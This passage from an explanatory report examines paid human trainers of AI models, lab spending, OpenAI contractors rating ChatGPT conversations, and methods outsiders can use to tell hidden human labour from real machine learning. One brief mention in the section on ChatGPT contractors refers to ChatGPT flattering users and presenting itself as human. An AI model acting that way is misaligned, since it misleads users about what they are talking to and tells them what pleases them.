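Part of the increase comes from higher hourly pay. Dawn describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who worked for five labelling platforms and earned between 5 and 25 cents per task. At the same time, Scale's subsidiary Outlier offered $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or writing code in Spanish. The contractors behind Handshake's and Mercor's growth include lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs, who grade models' answers. Surge charges premium prices for specialists in fields such as mathematics, law and coding, according to *Surge AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. TBPN Digest puts Surge's rates at two to five times Scale's.

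Much of this shift is due to better models. Forty contractors could greatly improve GPT-3, but a model that is already usually right improves little when someone confirms its answers. Its remaining mistakes are harder to find. For example, a person without legal training may not notice that a contract clause is unenforceable. A laboratory that wants useful corrections therefore has to hire people who know more than the model about at least part of the subject.

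Spending on human data can rise while the hours worked fall. A million dollars buys 200,000 hours at $5 an hour but only 20,000 at $50. The suppliers' revenue is good evidence that AI developers spend more on trainers, but weaker evidence that they use more trainers.

Low-paid labelling continues alongside the specialist work. Dawn reports that Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, paid about one cent for tasks that could take several hours. A Kenyan labeller described outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, which is hard to reconcile with the payments Dawn reported.

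Mercor is also investing in a product that may need less human time per training example. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. An expert can write a task once, along with a way to check the result, and a model can then attempt it thousands of times. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain settings, according to 茄子. Foody, who has a commercial interest in the matter, instead predicts that better models will increase the demand for specialised knowledge. Both predictions could be right if each expert's work trains more models on a wider range of jobs.

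### What laboratories spend on people and on computing

No leading AI laboratory appears to have published what it spends on human data. The best available accounts come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticise the filing for omitting how many tokens (small pieces of text) the company's models processed and what each cost. Those figures would help outsiders separate growth in usage from changes in price and cost.

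The filing does give the cost of computing. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Subtracting the third quarter leaves $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

The suppliers' revenue gives a rough idea of how much developers spend on human trainers. Mercor received about $560 million from all its model-making customers in that half-year. Even if Anthropic had paid all of it, that would have equalled only 6% of Anthropic's spending on computing. Handshake's annual rate comes to almost $500 million per half-year, and Surge's 2024 revenue to as much as $600 million. The three suppliers' revenue adds up to about $1.7 billion, or 19% of Anthropic's computing bill, but they also sell to other large developers with big computing bills of their own. Across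 these developers as a group, spending on outside trainers is probably less than a tenth of spending on computing. This estimate leaves out Scale, smaller suppliers and trainers whom the laboratories hire directly, and Surge may have grown a lot since 2024.

Anthropic's R&D spending suggests a similar limit on what it spends on human data. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports $2.4 billion in cost of revenue for the first half of 2026, plus $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for R&D. Together these exceed the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all its computing, so the $9.7 billion is probably its entire R&D expense, including researchers' pay. If so, and if the cost of revenue was almost all computing, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion of its R&D budget on computing and $3.2 billion on everything else. That $3.2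 billion would have to cover both human data and researchers' salaries.

Anthropic's cost of revenue is more useful for judging whether people are doing the models' work. It rose 135% in a year, while revenue rose 1,300%, to $16.3 billion, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to about 15. If people were completing customers' requests by hand, their pay should appear in this cost and grow with the number of requests. The 15 cents also has to cover computing, which leaves little for such workers. This reasoning depends on Anthropic classifying its workers correctly, because the pay of service workers recorded under R&D would not appear in the cost of revenue.

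However, the fall in cost doesn't measure learning, because computing costs can change sharply for reasons unrelated to trainers or the model's ability. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the next quarter the figure rose to 58 cents, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

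### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Company accounts can show the most a laboratory could have spent on trainers, but not what the trainers do. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents from projects to improve ChatGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) found that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with whole conversations attached.

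A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

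Contractors' ratings are training data for improving ChatGPT's later replies. ChatGPT answers users without waiting for these ratings, so people could still use it tomorrow if all the contractors stopped work tonight. The workforce is also far too small to answer ChatGPT's more than 900 million users by hand. OpenAI separately has people review some chats when it detects that a user may be planning to hurt somebody, but these reviewers don't write ChatGPT's replies either.

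Real conversations are valuable for training because they show what people ask. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, labels for prompts like those from its customers improved the model far more than large public datasets did. But using real conversations can compromise users' privacy. The dashboard hides usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through software that removes personal information, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. In some of the prompts that 404 Media saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written.

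The evidence that this work exists is strong, since it comes from internal documents and OpenAI responded by explaining its privacy measures. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. Neither the documents nor the replies show how much the ratings improved ChatGPT.

Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported a much larger number in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to an internal document cited there, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. That number is hard to compare with an ordinary workforce without knowing how many hours the contractors work. If ten thousand people each worked ten hours a week, they would work as many hours as 2,500 full-time employees. Some contractors also check others' work, so adding contractors doesn't increase the number of labels proportionally.

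### When trainers use AI

Some of these contractors were using AI to do the work. Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for it, and one contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts ban language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

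The ban makes sense even though Google researchers found that AI ratings trained a summarising model almost as well as human ratings did. OpenAI can produce AI ratings itself for much less money, and it then knows which model gave them and with what instructions. A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot charges a human price for AI ratings. If the chatbot misses a mistake that OpenAI hired a specialist to catch, the mistake may enter the training data as a good answer. Secret chatbot use also means that the number of contractors overstates how much human judgement the model receives.

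Another contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers. A calculation supports that. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random instead, the share of ratings favouring the better answer falls to 77%. If that tenth deliberately picks whichever answer seems worse, it falls to 74%. Most ratings still favour the better answer, but the company needs more of them to be sure. Sabotage would do more harm in a specialised subject where only two or three people rate each answer.

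### Trainers and the Remote Labor Index

While spending on trainers grew, AI agents became much better at finishing paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

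This is better evidence of learning than a company's automation rate, because an agent fails a project unless its work is good enough. The gain shows that AI systems improved while laboratories were paying for more human data, but not how much of the improvement came from that data.

Spending on computing grew over the same period, by a similar factor. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its half-yearly average for 2025, while Anthropic spent more than four times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Either increase could have helped raise the score, so comparing their timing can't separate their effects.

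A comparison between two of Anthropic's models suggests that computing mattered a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about 21% of the projects, roughly half as many as Fable 5.2. It was released only about two months earlier, and Anthropic could hardly have replaced all its human data in that time. According to Sacra, Anthropic charged two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1, the previous version, as for Opus 5.5, which suggests that the Fable models need more computing to run. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work on each task. The two models may also differ in their training data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

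Training methods and automatic checking changed too. The robot and mathematics experiments showed that a better method can get more out of the same demonstrations, and that a program can sometimes check answers in place of a person. A freelance project is usually harder to check than a sum, so human judgement may matter more there, but a program can still test whether code runs or a spreadsheet adds up.

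To measure the trainers' share, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice with the same computing and methods, but leave the newest human data out of one version. OpenAI came close to doing this with GPT-3 in a 2022 experiment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison for a current model, although both have the data and computing to make one.

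## How an outsider can test whether a system is learning

A customer or investor who can't see a company's training records can still send requests to its product and measure the replies. Some tests show whether a person is doing the work now, and others show whether the machine is improving. An outsider needs both kinds, because a robot can improve while a person watches it constantly, and a program can run for years without human help and never get better.

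Test requests should come from ordinary accounts. The founder of nate allegedly gave staff a list of potential investors so that the investors' orders would go through promptly. An investor who tested the app from a known email address would have learned very little about how it handled ordinary customers' orders.

### Response times

The simplest test is to send the same easy and hard requests every hour for several weeks and record how long each reply takes. A person typing 80 words a minute needs nearly four minutes to type a 300-word answer. If an answer of that length arrives in five seconds, software wrote or retrieved it, though a person may still have approved it.

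A short delay proves much less, because people can also respond quickly. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) describes a system that paid online workers a small wage to stay on call. They began work two to three seconds after receiving a message. A three-second pause in a drive-thru system could therefore come from a computer or a person.

Customers' impressions are also unreliable. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), a person secretly posed as a chatbot, and only 10.4% of participants suspected it, usually because the person made a typing error or took too long. In *A Study of Comfortability between Interactive AI and Human* (2023), participants correctly identified who had answered 61.5% of the time, but most thought a slow answer came from a machine, the opposite of what suspicious participants in the 2020 study concluded.

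The spread of response times is more useful than any single delay. If 80% of replies take about two seconds and the rest take between 40 seconds and three minutes, the slower 20% may be cases that the software passed to people. But a model that reasons for longer on hard questions would produce a similar pattern, and a company could hide the pattern by delaying every reply.

The times when a service slows down can help separate these explanations. Software tends to be slowest when demand is highest, whereas a service that relies on people may be slowest when its workers are asleep or on holiday. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted AI models were fewest between about 6 and 8 in the morning and peaked in the middle of the afternoon. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people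 were using it.

The best day for this test is a holiday in the workers' country but not in the customers'. For example, 9 April is a public holiday in the Philippines and usually an ordinary working day in the United States. If hard requests from American customers take twice as long that day while easy ones take no longer, people in the Philippines are probably handling the hard ones. Repeating the test on several holidays helps rule out an unrelated fault that slowed the service on one of them. Normal speed on a holiday proves little, because a company can pay staff to work that day or hire them in several countries.

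When software is supposed to act on a fixed schedule, irregular timing can also reveal that people are involved. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied a social network for AI agents, most of which woke at set intervals of four hours or more. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to analyse, 15.3% scored below 0.5, regular enough to suggest that software was acting alone, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human involvement.

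A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to check the method, because people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Checking timing works better for a product that is meant to deliver a report every night than for a drive-thru, where customers decide when the software has to act.

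A tester can also send a problem that software can solve faster than a person can read it. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes how Browser Use, a company that makes tools for AI agents, once tried this as a sign-up test. Its maths problem had random capitals, stray punctuation and numbers in the invented language Toki Pona. A correct answer within seconds shows that software handled that request, but not that it handles the others. A wrong answer may only mean that nobody built the software to solve puzzles.

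### Sudden bursts of requests

A company can add computers within minutes but can't hire and train people that fast. A burst test sends a few requests at a steady rate to establish normal response times, then sends a large number at once. If 20 workers each need three minutes per request and 200 requests arrive together, each worker has to handle ten, so the last customers wait half an hour.

Delays can grow sharply even before everyone is busy. Under Erlang's formula, a standard result in queueing theory, about 4% of customers have to wait when a team of ten has enough work to keep five of them busy on average. If demand rises until nine are busy on average, 67% have to wait.

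Computers can also run out of capacity, so the burst of requests should mix easy and hard ones. If every request slows down, the servers may be overloaded, but if only the hard ones do, people are more likely to be involved. The test can miss workers if the company has many idle. A big burst can also look like an attack or delay other customers, so a tester should stay within the contract's limits.

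A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 was a natural version of this test. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. Requests spiked and became backlogged, so some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

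The delays confirm that some rides depended on a person's answer. But they can't show how often cars need help on an ordinary day, because the blackout put many cars in the same unusual situation at once.

### How many people the work would take

For a very large service, arithmetic can rule out people doing all the work. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each asked ChatGPT one question a week and a person took one minute to answer it, the answers would take 20 million hours a week, which would require 500,000 people working 40 hours each.

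The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of users. With the one billion active users that CTV News reported, OpenAI would still need about 417,000 people. Ten thousand of its contractors, answering questions for 40 hours a week, could answer only 2% of those 1.2 billion questions.

The volume of text puts an even tighter limit on how much of it people could be writing. OpenAI reported processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces other companies use to access its models. Typing just 1% of that at 40 words a minute would require about 2.8 million people typing at any moment.

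This bound shows that people can't be answering every question, though they could still be answering a small share. Five thousand full-time workers could handle 1% of ChatGPT's questions in the first calculation. The bound also doesn't help with small companies. A start-up with 2,000 requests a week, each taking five minutes, could handle all of them by hand with about four people.

### A retest that went wrong

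The obvious way to test whether a machine is improving is to point out a mistake and try again later. Gary Smith, an economist who writes about the limits of AI, tried this with GPT-3 in 2022, and his experience shows that the result can easily mislead.

Smith (Mind Matters, 2022) asked GPT-3 in January whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got four contradictory answers. He asked again in March to see whether OpenAI's human labellers had fixed such mistakes, and got the same sensible answer twice. Other answers changed overnight. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 first replied that it depended on the situation, and the next day it chose the match. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it replied that there was no definitive answer.

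Smith concluded that people were rewriting the answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blog post, repeated his conclusion but later added OpenAI's statement that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith accepted that he was mistaken.

There were at least two better explanations. GPT-3's word choice was partly random, so the same question could get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, OpenAI had also changed the default model to one trained on human demonstrations and ratings.

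That commenter also tried variants of one of Smith's questions. GPT-3 consistently answered that sour milk wouldn't improve grape juice. It gave the same answer for sour cream, but for wine with sour cream it answered that there was no definitive answer. The commenter suspected that a person had supplied the answer about grape juice. That is possible, but the pattern is weak evidence because nobody had recorded how GPT-3 answered the variants before the change.

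Retesting only the prompts a system failed can also make chance look like improvement. The researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus gave 157 tests to an earlier version of GPT-3, which passed 71. The blogger Scott Alexander later gave a newer version six of the prompts the earlier one had failed, and it got four right. If the earlier version had a 45% chance of passing any test on each attempt, it would have passed at least four of the six on a second attempt about a quarter of the time. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, including the tests GPT-3 had originally passed.

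### Designing a repeated test

A tester can avoid most of these problems by preparing all the cases before the first test. For a drive-thru, that might mean collecting 1,000 realistic orders with agreed correct answers and randomly dividing them into five sets of 200. One is a fixed set, which the tester keeps secret and uses every quarter. The other four are fresh sets, one for each quarter. The random split should make the fresh sets about equally difficult.

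The fixed set is better at detecting small changes, because the tester compares results on the same cases. Suppose the system gets 40 of the 200 wrong in the first quarter and 30 wrong in the second, because it corrected 15 old mistakes and made 5 new ones. If nothing had changed and answers varied at random, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. With fresh cases, the tester would need about 900 in each quarter to reliably detect the same fall in error, from 20% to 15%. Fresh sets of 200 are enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10%.

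The tester also needs fresh sets because the company receives the fixed set's requests in every test and could train on them, even unintentionally. If the system makes fewer errors over time on the fixed set but not on fresh cases, it has probably learned those particular cases rather than how to do the task.

Each set should also include questions with different kinds of correct answer, in realistic proportions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, using 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, which called almost every number composite. The June version would have seemed nearly perfect on a test with only composites and almost useless on one with only primes.

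The way a tester marks answers can produce false changes too. Durner criticises the same study in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber* because one reported decline came from a faulty marking script and a change in GPT-4's behaviour. When another programmer corrected the script, the newer version of GPT-4 scored better than the old one. A tester should keep the original replies so that others can mark them again.

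Scores can even vary with the hour and day of the test. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no lasting trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in average scores and moved the score by 14% of the full scale from peak to trough. A company's system could therefore appear to have improved if it was tested first at a low point and later at a high point, even if the model is unchanged. The tester should use the same days and hours each quarter, or test often enough to average out the cycles. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project of this kind, questioned ChatGPT every day as well as every month.

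Methods from laboratory measurement can show how far to trust the result. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compares two samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, and then changes the model by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. An outsider can't retrain a company's model, but can run the test twice on the same day and try it on older and newer versions of a public model.

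Kaplan also argues that anyone who reports "no change" should say how large a change the test could have missed. If ten answers in the fixed set improved and ten got worse, the measured error rate would stay the same. But with only 200 cases, the true rate could still have risen or fallen by about four percentage points.

The model's settings can also affect what a test finds. Kaplan trained one model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice. When it reasoned before answering, it behaved normally even after training on data that was three-quarters harmful, but its behaviour shifted steadily when reasoning was turned off. A tester who uses only one setting can miss a change that customers would notice in another.

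### Patched answers and general learning

To find out what happens to corrections, the tester can collect 40 of the system's errors and report a random half through the normal complaints channel. Three months later, the tester retries all 40, along with close variants of each. The unreported half serves as a comparison, because some mistakes disappear by chance.

If the system failed on "two cheeseburgers without onions", the tester could try variants such as "two cheeseburgers, hold the onions" and "three hamburgers without pickles". The tester should also order "two cheeseburgers with extra onions", because a crude fix might leave onions out of every cheeseburger. Different wordings of the same order aren't independent cases, since a system that understands one is likely to understand the others.

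| Reported errors | Close variants of them | Unreported errors and fresh cases | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | Still wrong | No better | The company hasn't used the report, or the test came too soon |
| Corrected | Still wrong | No better | A patched answer |
| Corrected | Mostly corrected | No better | Learning about one kind of case |
| Corrected | Mostly corrected | Better, but less so than the reported errors | General learning, helped by the reports |
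| Better | Better | Better by the same amount | An improvement that didn't depend on the reports |

If the system now gets 18 of the 20 reported errors right but only 3 of the 20 unreported ones, reporting the errors almost certainly caused the difference. If it also fails on most variants of the reported cases, the company has probably stored the correct answers or trained on those exact cases. That helps a customer who often places the same order but does little for the next customer.

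This test measures the people and the software together. If remote workers handle hard orders, a manager might have told them about the onions. The tester should check how quickly the corrected replies arrive and repeat some of the orders on the workers' holidays. Replies that are correct and too fast for a person are the best evidence that the software has improved.

### Detecting a change in the model

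A tester who can send written prompts to a model can also find out whether the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, such as the same service on two dates. Their test compares the replies position by position. If the replies differ more between sources than within them, the models are probably different.

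In simulations, the test detected changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, with a median success rate of 77.4%. It could also detect additional training on computer code when the model was given passages from Wikipedia to continue, so the prompts needn't match what the company trained on. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave significantly different replies from the versions Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

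Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of its reply. Even one step of additional training shifted these probabilities detectably. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities.

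In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give two different first tokens. A tiny change in the model can make it stop giving one of them. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One supplier's public records confirmed that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of 52 cents per service a year.

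A detected change may come from something other than the model, and it may not be an improvement. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. These methods are therefore most useful alongside the repeated test. If scores rise in the same week that the model changes, the new model is a likely cause. If the model seems to have stayed the same, the tester should look for other causes of the rise, such as added workers.

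These methods won't work on a drive-thru that only takes spoken orders, because the tester can't send prompts straight to the model. They work better on chatbots and writing tools, or for an investor who can get direct access.

### Other reasons for better results

Hidden workers can raise scores on every part of the repeated test, including fresh cases. If a company doubles its remote staff and sends them more of the hard requests, customers will get better answers even though the software hasn't changed. The signs of this are slower replies to hard requests and a bigger slowdown on the workers' holidays. The surest evidence is how many hours people worked, which only the company can supply.

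A company's own figures rise when it takes on businesses that are easier to automate, but an outsider's test results don't, because the test cases stay the same. A coffee kiosk with 12 drinks, for example, is easier to automate than a burger restaurant with 80 items. Regular customers may also learn which phrases the machine understands, so a site's results can improve without any change in the software.

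If the firm loosened its threshold for automating replies, the automation rate would rise without any learning, and the tester would see more fast replies and more wrong ones.

A better model from a supplier counts as learning, but it isn't evidence that the company's own trainers improved anything. With a new supplier model, scores would probably jump on a single date for both reported and unreported errors, and rivals that use the same supplier might improve at about the same time.

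An outsider can sometimes check which supplier's model a product uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. It combined a method for identifying models from their replies with the test by Gao and colleagues. It found, for example, that one service sold a model as GPT-5 whose replies differed significantly from those of the official version. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

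### Figures to ask a company for

Tests from outside can show that something has improved, but the company's own records are usually necessary to find out why. A customer, investor or regulator should ask for these figures every quarter, with the same definitions each time:

- Human minutes per task, counting everyone who helps, including remote workers, contractors and the customer's own staff.
- The error rate among automated tasks, from a random sample that someone outside the company has checked.
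- Every change to the confidence threshold, with its date and the results just before and after it.
- All of these results for each site, with the date the site opened.

The first figure needs to count everyone because Presto's measure of intervention left out its remote workers. A restaurant can time its own staff, and an investor can compare the reported minutes with the hours on the payroll. A regulator can order a company to hand over its logs. This may be necessary because all seven robotaxi companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their cars needed remote help.

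A reader who knows when each site opened can compare sites at the same age. If restaurants that opened in January needed a person for 50% of orders in their third month, and similar restaurants that opened in July needed one for 35% in their third month, the system may have learned from the earlier sites. A single average for all sites would hide this, especially if the company kept opening new ones.

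The table shows an invented company that takes restaurant orders with the same model all year. It handles 100,000 orders in the first quarter and 200,000 in each later quarter. A person who helps with an order spends two minutes on it.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate the company reports | 40% | 55% | 68% | 88% |
| Automation rate, counting everyone's help | 40% | 55% | 68% | 68% |
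| Minutes per order, company's workers only | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Minutes per order, by anyone | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Errors among automated orders | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Confidence threshold | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Automation rate at the original restaurants | 40% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| The same restaurants' orders, rerun at the 95% threshold | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The reported automation rate more than doubles, for a different reason each quarter. In the second quarter, the company adds coffee kiosks, where the software can complete 70% of orders alone. The overall rate rises to 55%, although nothing changes at the original restaurants.

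In the third quarter, the company lowers its threshold from 95% to 85%. The software now completes another 26,000 orders by itself but gets about one in eight of these wrong, which doubles the error rate among automated orders. In the fourth quarter, a fifth of all orders move from the company's remote workers to restaurant staff. The company doesn't count the staff's help, so it reports an automation rate of 88%, while the true rate stays at 68%.

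Human minutes per order fall by almost half over the year even counting everyone's help, so an investor who asked only for that figure would still be misled. To produce the last row, the company has to save a sample of orders from the original restaurants each quarter and run them through the current software at the old threshold. If the model had learned, the figures in that row would have risen while the error rate among the orders it completed stayed at 2%.
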